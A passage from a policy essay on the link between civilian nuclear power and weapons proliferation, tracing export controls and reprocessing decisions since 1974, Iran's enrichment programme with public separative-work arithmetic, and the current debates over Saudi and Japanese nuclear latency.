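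In August 1974 Kissinger told his staff to approach the other nuclear exporters. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) prints the transcript, in which he says he is reluctant to have the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when other countries had more to fear. He chose a small, quiet meeting of seven governments: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. French officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus.

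The group agreed on guidelines in late 1975. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a buyer's government had to promise not to use its purchases for any nuclear explosion, including the "peaceful" kind India had claimed. It also had to protect the material physically, accept limits on passing it on, and get the seller's permission before enriching uranium above 20 per cent in an imported plant. The sellers promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, but did not ban these exports.

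The seven supplier countries could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which required inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. Without that rule, a country could do what India did and buy inspected power reactors while running an uninspected plutonium plant elsewhere. Britain judged in September 1975 that four of the seven supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. France refused because the rule would have tied its exports to a treaty it rejected. In August, British officials had explored an alternative called "contamination", under which any plant that handled inspected material would come under inspection, but the Americans doubted it would work.

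The US Congress imposed the rule on American exports alone. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, countries without nuclear weapons had about two years to accept full-scope safeguards if they wanted to keep buying American reactors and fuel. Customers needed American consent to reprocess American fuel, and the United States would end nuclear exports to any country without nuclear weapons that exploded a nuclear device. The Act also required the president to renegotiate existing contracts, since these conditions went beyond them.

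India was the first hard case because it refused full-scope safeguards but had a contract with the United States for fuel for the Tarapur power station. President Jimmy Carter approved two more shipments in 1980 over the objections of federal nuclear regulators, and the Senate allowed them by a margin of two votes. In 1982 France took over as supplier, with American agreement. The United States lost a customer because of the Act, which brought no additional Indian reactors under inspection.

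The suppliers stopped meeting in 1978 and did not meet regularly again until 1991, after the Gulf War had revealed how much Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme. By then France had changed its position, and the group adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the group wrote them into its guidelines in 1993 as a condition of significant new sales, except for supplies essential to the safety of existing plants. The group also began to control dual-use industrial goods, such as machine tools, that could help a weapons programme.

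In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. According to Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India offered in return to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under inspection, and refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. India could still keep its military plants closed to inspectors.

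### Ford, Carter and reprocessing

American utilities had expected to send their used fuel to reprocessing plants and burn the recovered plutonium. A large commercial plant was under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina. After 1974, officials began to ask how the United States could urge other countries to do without such plants while building one itself.

In a 1976 memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, President Gerald Ford's advisers told him that reprocessing was "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years. They also recommended that he reaffirm the American intention to use more nuclear power. Ford followed this advice in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976), issued on 28 October, five days before he lost the election. He called nuclear energy "one of the best hopes" for meeting demand, but said that the country should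 no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable and should go ahead with it only if the world could manage the proliferation risk. He asked all exporters to stop transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years.

Carter had promised during his campaign to delay the Barnwell reprocessing plant. On 7 April 1977 he announced that the United States would "defer indefinitely" commercial reprocessing and the recycling of plutonium. The plant would get no federal encouragement or money, according to the text reproduced by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Carter also postponed commercial breeder reactors, which would have depended on reprocessed plutonium.

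Neither president turned against power stations. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) describes Carter as trying to have it both ways, by offering environmentalists a stand against proliferation while assuring the industry that he accepted commercial reactors. The two positions were consistent, though, because reactors could run on fresh uranium and utilities could store the used fuel, so stopping reprocessing had little effect on the electricity supply. It was also doubtful that recycling plutonium would save money. Lovins and colleagues report that an international study that was generally enthusiastic about plutonium still found little appeal in recycling it in ordinary reactors.

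Carter hoped that other governments would follow the American example, the nuclear engineer David Rossin recalls in a critical account published by PBS, but the main ones did not. Britain and France went ahead with large plants that took in foreign fuel, and Carter himself let Japan start a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977. Lovins and colleagues point out that the United States could legally veto reprocessing of fuel it had enriched but chose not to use that power against its allies.

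### What became of the sales

American officials had more success with particular deals, though the results varied a great deal.

| Buyer | What it wanted | What became of the deal | What the country did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A French reprocessing plant | South Korea gave it up in early 1976 under American pressure | Built many power reactors and no bomb |
| Taiwan | Reprocessing equipment from Europe, and a laboratory of its own | Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop, and then dismantled the laboratory | Tried again in secret; the United States ended the effort in 1988 |
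| Pakistan | A French reprocessing plant | France withdrew in 1978 | Enriched uranium with centrifuges and tested bombs in 1998 |
| Brazil | West German reactors with enrichment and reprocessing plants | West Germany refused to cancel, but Brazil never got a working commercial plant of either kind | Developed centrifuges in secret, then accepted full inspection in the 1990s |
| Iran | Western reactors and the option to reprocess | The United States sought a veto over reprocessing; the 1979 revolution ended the talks | Revived its nuclear programme in the 1980s |

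South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, and South Korea also needed American loans for its reactors. Both governments gave way when the United States threatened to withdraw this support. Taiwan is the closest parallel to India because it had a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the same family as CIRUS, but in Taiwan's case the United States kept watching and had the power to make the government stop.

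The German sale to Brazil failed mainly for reasons other than American pressure. The deal called for up to eight large reactors, but Brazil ran short of money and completed only one of them in the following 25 years. West Germany's enrichment method, which forced uranium gas at high speed around a tightly curved wall, used too much electricity to be practical. American pressure did persuade West Germany to announce in 1977 that it would sign no further contracts to export reprocessing plants.

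American officials spent years getting France to cancel Pakistan's reprocessing plant, and by the time they succeeded, Pakistan was well advanced on the other route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium for power stations, and he took centrifuge designs home. His programme bought ordinary industrial parts that no export list covered. Stewart finds that Britain had information about these purchases as early as 1976. But the suppliers were deadlocked over full-scope safeguards and then stopped meeting, so arranging controls item by item took several years. He adds that the Carter administration's "near single-minded focus" on reprocessing made the wider work on export controls harder.

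The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, then restored it on a large scale after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Targeted controls work only if governments choose the right targets and keep enforcing the controls when they conflict with other goals, and in Pakistan governments fell short on both. The case also weakens the argument for judging power stations separately from their fuel supply, because Pakistan's centrifuge design came from a civilian enrichment company.

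### The case for giving up nuclear power

In 1976, before Carter took office, the physicist Amory Lovins promised in *Energy Strategy* that a world which chose efficiency and renewable energy over large power stations would achieve the "virtual elimination" of proliferation. By 1980, writing with L. Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross, he considered the Ford and Carter policy right about reprocessing but far too narrow. They argued that the two administrations had made ordinary reactors look safe by calling plutonium recycling dangerous.

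Some opponents of nuclear power thought any government could obtain bomb material, either by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Tens or hundreds of crude centrifuges might enrich enough uranium for one bomb, though it could take years. The opponents also argued that inspectors could not reliably prevent this, and that governments often did nothing about the violations they found. When a ship carrying 200 tons of uranium disappeared in 1968, European authorities kept the theft secret for nearly ten years. The IAEA's members unanimously elected Pakistan to the agency's board while newspapers were reporting its bomb programme.

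Lovins and colleagues' central argument was that civilian nuclear power gives cover to weapons programmes. If nobody used nuclear power, there would be almost no innocent reason to mine uranium, run a research reactor, or buy heavy water and very pure graphite. Such goods would be scarce, and attempts to get them would be conspicuous and, for the first time, "unambiguously military in intent". Lovins and colleagues hoped this would stop the larger number of governments that might move gradually towards a bomb under a peaceful label, though they did not expect it to stop a determined and resourceful one.

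Their claim that the world would lose nothing by giving up reactors rested partly on how little oil reactors could replace. Only about a tenth of the world's oil went to making electricity. They calculated that replacing every oil-fired power station in the industrial countries with reactors overnight in 1975 would have cut those countries' oil use by just 12 per cent, and that spending the same money on insulation and efficient cars would have saved more.

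The point about cover fits India, where plans for breeder reactors gave the Trombay plant a civilian purpose. But abandoning nuclear power removes that cover only if nearly every country does it. Lovins and colleagues conceded that France and the Soviet Union were still building reactors, and as long as a few large countries ran them, uranium mining and the trade in nuclear equipment would have an ordinary explanation. Scientific research also gave cover, as CIRUS had shown. Lovins and colleagues would have allowed small reactors for medical isotopes under special controls, as a targeted exception to a broad ban.

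The physicist John Holdren wanted governments to count the weapons risk along with the other costs and benefits when they compared energy sources. He is often grouped with the abolitionists because he called his 1983 article "The Connection Is Dangerous", but he did not ask anyone to close reactors. Miller quotes the article's main argument, that a power programme lowers the cost of a bomb so far that building one may become an "irresistible temptation", even for a government facing a threat too weak to make it start from nothing. In the extract printed by the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1983), Holdren says he does not claim that the weapons link makes nuclear power intolerable in all circumstances. Harvard Magazine's *Is Nuclear Power Scalable?* shows him twenty years later working with colleagues on how to keep the nuclear option open.

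In the same newsletter, the nuclear engineer Bernard Spinrad replied that the connection was "tenuous". He argued that there was essentially no technical barrier to making a bomb, so withholding reactors would not prevent one. He considered a power programme a discouraging route to weapons, and said that for 25 years many countries had accepted nuclear power as a trade-off against having weapons. In his view, the only barriers that worked were agreements among governments and a shared belief that proliferation was unsafe and useless.

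Spinrad was right about the importance of agreements, but he underrated the technical barriers. If those barriers had not mattered, South Korea and Taiwan would have had no reason to seek foreign reprocessing equipment, and the United States would have had no reason to risk quarrels with its allies to stop them. His claim about trade-offs has better support. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 while it was seeking a power reactor from Canada, which had made ratification a condition of the sale.

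Scientific American's *Nuclear Power, Nuclear Weapons and International Stability* warned that irresolution about nuclear power in the United States might undermine the country's own efforts against proliferation. If the United States stopped selling reactors, it could no longer attach conditions to their sale. Lovins and colleagues answered that the United States was protecting leverage it rarely used. That was fair about Europe and Japan, but not about South Korea, which the United States pressured partly through reactor loans.

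Some positions fall between these two. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018), in *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link*, accept that reactors give a country a big start towards a bomb, and conclude that the United States should export fewer of them and insist on the "gold standard", under which a buyer renounces enrichment and reprocessing. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear weapons vs. nuclear energy*, want to end the production and use of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium everywhere, and say they discuss nuclear power only in relation to that goal. Such a ban would leave most of today's power reactors running.

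### Did the weapons link slow construction?

Giving up reactors could do a lot of harm. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. Those emissions equal roughly two years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at the 2009 rate. Kharecha and Hansen worked out how much coal and gas would have been needed to make the same electricity, then applied typical death and emission rates for those fuels.

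Those figures describe the benefit of reactors that exist. The policy analyst Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that reactors never built could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. His calculation generously assumes that the rapid growth and falling costs of the 1960s would have continued for decades. By his own account, the trend in costs began to reverse in the late 1960s, several years before India's test.

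There is little evidence that the weapons link caused much of this loss. Lovins and colleagues, who had good reason to credit the anti-nuclear movement, blamed the market. They cite an analysis of American plants which found that, after allowing for inflation, the cost of building a reactor rose more than twice as fast as the cost of building a coal plant between 1971 and 1978. American utilities also greatly overestimated demand for electricity. Over six years, they forecast that peak demand would grow by an average of 7.8 per cent in the following year, but it grew by an average of 2.9 per cent. They cancelled 27 more reactors than they ordered between 1974 and 1979. Forecasts of nuclear capacity fell just as steeply in Canada, where there were essentially no procedural barriers to building.

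This account also suited their argument, since a failing industry would be no loss. But other evidence supports it. France had nuclear weapons and disagreed with the other suppliers over safeguards, yet it began its major expansion of nuclear power in 1974, the year of the Indian test. In the United States, voters in seven states rejected measures to restrict nuclear power in 1976. In 1979 Carter was still pursuing a bill to speed up the licensing of new reactors when the accident at Three Mile Island ended its chances for that year, according to The Press' *Blow to Carter scheme* (1979).

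The weapons link may still have had an indirect effect. Ford's advisers noted that opponents were exploiting the uncertainty over reprocessing and waste, and the deferral of reprocessing left utilities with spent fuel they had planned to send away. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a method for disposing of the waste. In *Power Plants & Weapons*, Elmer and Harris also describe demonstrations on the anniversaries of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that called for an end to power stations as well as bombs.

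The effects of fear and cost are also difficult to separate, because safety rules made reactors more expensive and public fear encouraged stricter rules. If Weart is right, some of that fear began with the bomb, though nobody has measured how much. Even a small share would matter, since one per cent of Lang's upper figure is 95,000 deaths. But any such effect came more from a general dread of radiation than from the argument that reactors help governments build weapons. The measures meant to prevent weapons-building, such as inspection and the deferral of reprocessing, left utilities free to build as many reactors as they wanted.

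### The return of plutonium fuel

President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981. Lovins and Lovins (1981), in *Peddling Nuclear Power*, predicted that his nuclear policy would spread bombs. Lifting the ban had little effect in the United States, because no company found reprocessing worth the money, and the plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened. The campaign group SRS Watch, in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (2024), credits Carter with sparing the state a vast store of commercial plutonium and waste. It also complains that President Joe Biden's Energy Department paid for new research on reprocessing.

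President Donald Trump went much further. In May 2025 he signed an executive order, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, that required officials to recommend a national policy on used fuel that would include recycling and reprocessing. The order also halted most of a programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium from the weapons stockpile, and directed the Energy Department to offer the plutonium to industry as reactor fuel. The department invited companies to apply for it that October. Supporters say the plutonium could start up new kinds of reactor while other fuel is scarce, and that recycling would reduce waste.

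Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who has long worked on plutonium security, called the fuel plan "insanity" when Reuters reported it in August 2025. He said it would repeat an earlier attempt to turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, which the government abandoned in 2018 after spending billions of dollars on an unfinished plant. The plan is also open to the objection Ford and Carter acted on, that a country using separated plutonium commercially is in a poor position to ask others not to.

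American policy abroad has moved in the same direction. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, where it had stopped a reprocessing plant half a century earlier. A month later, according to a Kyodo report summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 12/18/25* (2025), a source in the Japanese prime minister's office said that Japan should possess nuclear weapons but called the idea unrealistic. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium from its power programme, most of it stored in Britain and France.

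## Iran: uranium enrichment under a civilian programme

Iran has one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies its fuel. Yet by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level far above what an ordinary power station needs. Iran enriched uranium, whereas India had used plutonium. As far as outsiders know, Iran has not built a bomb.

### An American reactor and European centrifuges

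The United States helped start Iran's programme. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement in 1957 under Atoms for Peace, and in 1967 the Tehran Research Reactor started up on American fuel. Iranian scientists and engineers also trained in the United States, as Ramana (2026) notes in *The Innate and Inseparable Ties Between Nuclear Weapons and Energy*. Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The Shah then planned about 20 power reactors, and a West German company began building the first two at Bushehr in 1975. He also bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, expecting it to supply fuel.

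The 1979 revolution stopped nearly all of this. Iran never received enriched uranium from Eurodif, the United States cut off fuel for the research reactor, and Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished reactors at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War. Iranian officials have cited this history ever since as the reason to make their own fuel. They have a point, because suppliers did abandon Iran for political reasons.

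Enrichment work began in secret in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Iranian officials met members of A. Q. Khan's network in Dubai and bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts. In the mid-1990s they bought components for about 500 machines and drawings of a more advanced model. Khan's designs came from Urenco, so Iran's first centrifuge, the IR-1, descends from a machine built to make power-station fuel and later used in Pakistan's bomb programme. The network also gave Iran a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape with little use outside a bomb. Iran told inspectors it had never asked for this document.

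In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Keeping the plant secret was not clearly illegal at that stage. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the older safeguards rule required a government to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had already broken its obligations by importing uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and by feeding uranium gas into test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. In 2009 the American, British and French governments revealed a second undeclared enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

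Iran has always insisted that its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Cross-country datasets usually list Iran among the countries that have sought a bomb.

### How much of the work is done at 5 per cent

In a cascade, each centrifuge passes its slightly enriched gas forward to the next machine and its slightly depleted gas back to the previous one, as the Belfer Center at Harvard explains. Engineers measure the total effort in separative work units, or SWU. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defines separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and by the separating power of each. The amount needed for a particular batch is

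$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$F$, $P$ and $T$ are the kilograms of uranium that go in (the feed), come out enriched (the product) and remain as waste (the tails). Each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. $V$ measures how far the two isotopes are apart: it is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. Because no uranium-235 disappears along the way, the amounts of feed and waste follow from the product:

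$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}, \qquad T = F - P$$

Suppose the feed is natural uranium containing 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the waste at every stage contains 0.3 per cent, and no material is lost or remixed. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent then takes 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of waste. The work required is 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.7713) − (218.25 × 4.8689), or about 193 separative work units (SWU). A bomb containing 25 kilograms of this uranium would take about 4,800 SWU.

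The calculation can also stop partway and start again from there.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium at that level needed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | SWU still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 218 kg | 193 | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 19 kg | 56 | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 18 | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 | 98 per cent |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because the centrifuges have the most material to process then. Enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent removes about 199 of the original 218 kilograms.

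The shares depend only slightly on the assumptions. With waste at 0.2 per cent, they become 73, 91 and 98 per cent. A government in a hurry would discard richer waste, which takes more uranium but less work. The Federation of American Scientists describes this trade-off in *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*. If the government started with 60 per cent uranium and left waste at 20 per cent, it would already have done 99 per cent of the work. Iran's 440.9 kilograms would then yield about 250 kilograms at 90 per cent, enough for ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has also put the number of bombs at ten.

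Each of those bombs would need only about 56 more SWU. Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, bases its estimates on cascades of 174 centrifuges. If each centrifuge produced 5 SWU a year, a plausible figure for Iran's advanced models, one cascade could finish enriching the uranium for one bomb in a little over three weeks. This estimate excludes the time needed to build a secret plant and set up the centrifuges.

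The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to infer a plant's purpose from its size. A reactor like the one at Bushehr uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which at 4.5 per cent enrichment takes about 125,000 SWU. A plant big enough to supply that fuel could therefore make material for about 25 bombs a year, while a plant big enough for only one bomb a year would need about 25 years to make one year's fuel. Iran planned about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but even that many first-generation machines would have fallen well short of supplying Bushehr.

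Enrichment is the hardest nuclear case for separating civilian from military use, because nobody can remove a centrifuge's ability to make bomb material without also removing its ability to make fuel. Governments can limit the number of machines, the enrichment level and the stockpile, and have inspectors monitor the pipes, but these measures all depend on the owner continuing to accept them.

### The 2015 agreement and 60 per cent

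Iran accepted such limits in July 2015 in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, and to use about 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment. It sent nearly all its existing enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections far beyond the usual ones, as Bunn (2026) recalls in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*. The negotiators wanted to keep Iran's "breakout time", the estimated time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, at about a year.

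For nearly three years the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in January 2021 it enriched uranium to 20 per cent. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the newer rule on reporting new plants early. It reached 60 per cent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

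Iran said the 20 per cent uranium was fuel for a research reactor and the 60 per cent uranium was material for medical isotopes. The quantities are hard to reconcile with either purpose. By June 2025 the 60 per cent uranium, for which Iran had little civilian use, made up about 5 per cent of the gas stockpile by weight but, on the assumptions above, accounted for about half the separative work, or enrichment effort, that had gone into it.

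By late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, according to *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). USIP thought Iran would then need several months or more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. Inspectors are much less likely to see this later work. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points out that Iran could make the other components at laboratory scale while enrichment continued.

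### The strikes and what inspectors lost

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. At the time, American and Iranian negotiators were still exchanging proposals and had not settled whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

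Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but early intelligence assessments suggested a delay of only months, according to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025). Before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon. Afterwards they raised the estimate to a year. In May 2026, after a second and larger war, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reported that the estimate was still one year.

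That second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva. American and Israeli forces mainly attacked conventional military targets this time, but they also hit some nuclear sites. A ceasefire followed in April. A memorandum in June gave Washington and Tehran until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and on sanctions, but they missed the deadline. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that diplomacy was still possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. The secretary of its national security council repeated that position, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

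The IAEA no longer knows how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it did not declare until June. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran answers that normal inspection is impossible while the American president threatens to bomb the sites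 again.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but by the American government's own estimate it set the programme back about three months. Inspectors also lost track of uranium that is 98 or 99 per cent of the way to weapon grade. The 2015 limits had kept the stockpile small and visible to inspectors for as long as both sides observed them.

### How much Bushehr mattered

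Bushehr is the only nuclear facility in Iran that inspectors have been able to enter since the 2026 war began, most recently in September. Russia supplies its fuel, enriched to 4.5 per cent, and has agreed to take back the used fuel, including the plutonium. The station was unfinished and in a war zone when Iran began buying centrifuge designs, and it first supplied electricity in 2011, nine years after Natanz was exposed.

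Khan's designs mattered far more. Even with his drawings and parts, Iran took well over a decade to get from its first purchase to the plant at Natanz, and it would have needed longer without them. Secrecy mattered too, since Iran hid its early testing from inspectors. During the 1990s the United States pressed Russia not to complete the Bushehr reactor while Iran was buying enrichment equipment through Dubai, so some of the suspicion was misdirected at Bushehr.

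A power programme did give Iran an excuse for enrichment. A government that plans 20 reactors can say it will need fuel, and the treaty's Article IV gave this claim legal weight. But Bushehr itself was weak support for the claim because it already had a fuel supplier. Iran could also have found an excuse without a power station. It cited the Tehran Research Reactor when it first enriched to 20 per cent in 2010. In the February 2026 talks it offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume at a scale based on planned research reactors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*.

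Iran therefore provides little evidence against power stations that run on imported fuel, but a good deal against the spread of enrichment. That includes civilian enrichment in countries nobody suspects, since Iran's first centrifuge designs were stolen from Urenco in the Netherlands. Lovins and colleagues would have said that Urenco would not have existed without reactors. That is true, but European governments could also have guarded the designs better.

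### By-product or hedge?

Iran had nuclear latency by any definition. People disagree about whether latency in general is an innocent result of civilian work or a hedge, in which a government deliberately keeps open the option of building a bomb.

Alvin Chew, a researcher in Singapore, argues in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) that a country can enrich uranium without seeking a bomb. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium under inspection, and he says none of them intends to build weapons. He thinks discouraging governments from wanting a bomb is more important than restricting their ability to make one, and that inspectors should supplement their technical data with intelligence about a government's intentions.

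Ramana, a physicist who has written extensively on India's programme, thinks every country with nuclear power gets closer to a bomb. He quotes Wayne Eyre, a retired head of Canada's armed forces, who said in early 2026 that Canada should keep its options open and had the civilian infrastructure and scientists to do so. "It's all about hedging," Eyre said. Canadian officials quickly repeated that the country did not want nuclear weapons.

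Some American experts now discuss nuclear hedging by allies as a policy. For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 of them about whether the United States might allow or help allies to acquire nuclear capabilities. Five defined the idea as latency built on civilian energy programmes, which would leave an ally only months from a working device, and South Korea was a frequent example. Half of the 42 said people in their circles viewed such proliferation negatively, but 19 thought opinion was positive, mixed or moving that way.

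Chew is right that the ability to make a bomb does not prove an intention to make one. His remedy is less convincing because outsiders judge intentions less accurately than capabilities, as they did with India before 1974. Intentions can also change with a new government, even though the centrifuge hall remains. Ramana treats quite different degrees of latency as the same. Canada has reactors and skilled people but no enrichment plant, so it would have to develop enrichment, which Iran had already mastered.

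A government's actions can reveal more about its aims than its statements do. Iran hid plants, produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it hardly needed, and stopped inspections that could have reassured its critics. A need for electricity explains none of these choices. They fit an effort to keep open the option of building a bomb much better, though some also fit an attempt to gain bargaining power against sanctions. Being close to a bomb did not deter an attack on Iran, if that was what it hoped.

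Japan is a harder test for the theory of hedging. It has a large reactor fleet, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, and it applies the Additional Protocol. It holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, about 1,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity and far more potential bomb material than Iran ever had. Its fuel plants belong to a real electricity industry. Yet in 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said that the reactors would let Japan make warheads fairly quickly and called this a tacit deterrent. A by-product of civilian nuclear power can become a hedge once politicians value it as one, even if the equipment stays the same.

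### Who else should enrich?

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, but it has said since 2011 that it would match Iran's nuclear capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told an American interviewer in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible". In July 2026 the United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to enrichment there, depending on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. The agreement should come into force in December 2026, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), although a Democratic-controlled Congress could make it hard to carry out.

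Supporters of the US nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia expect it to bring American companies business and give Washington influence over what the Saudis build. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said it upholds the "highest standards" of safety and nonproliferation, quoted in PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation*. The Washington Examiner's *A Saudi nuclear deal worth making* supports Saudi enrichment under the right conditions.

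Chew argues more generally for wider access. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American ban on importing its enriched uranium takes full effect in 2028, so buyers have reason to worry about supply. He also thinks it unfair to deny newcomers what Japan already has. But he acknowledges that many planned small reactors will use fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which shortens the path to a bomb. On the figures above, a country that stockpiles 20 per cent fuel has a third as much work left per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium as one that stockpiles 5 per cent fuel.

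The main objection to the Saudi deal is that it provides for too little inspection. The deal does not require the Additional Protocol, and its substitute applies only to sites where Americans and Saudis work together. The substitute would give inspectors no right to follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere, as the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) explains. Iran did its undeclared work at the kind of site this arrangement would not cover. CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* warns that the United States may be helping Saudi Arabia keep open the option of building nuclear weapons.

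Other countries may ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with the United States, but it can seek a revision if a neighbour gets a better deal (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The commercial case for a Saudi enrichment plant is weak, because the kingdom has not yet built a power reactor and Ferguson's threshold was more than eight reactors.

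Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* suggests that the Saudis could instead invest in an enrichment plant in the United States. This would give them a stake in the fuel supply without centrifuges on Saudi soil. The Shah bought a similar stake in Eurodif, but Iran never got the fuel, so the Saudis would want a guarantee that would still hold in a dispute with Washington.

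## What the record of all countries shows

The nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan and Iran are well known because they caused alarm. Countries that ran reactors for decades without trying to build a bomb get much less attention, so the weapons link can look stronger than it is. Two political scientists each tried to avoid this problem by comparing all countries over about half a century, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

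### Fuhrmann's count of agreements

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one government offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received this help were more likely than others to start a weapons programme, and more likely to end up with a bomb. The risk rose even when the help was training for scientists or a research reactor, rather than an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

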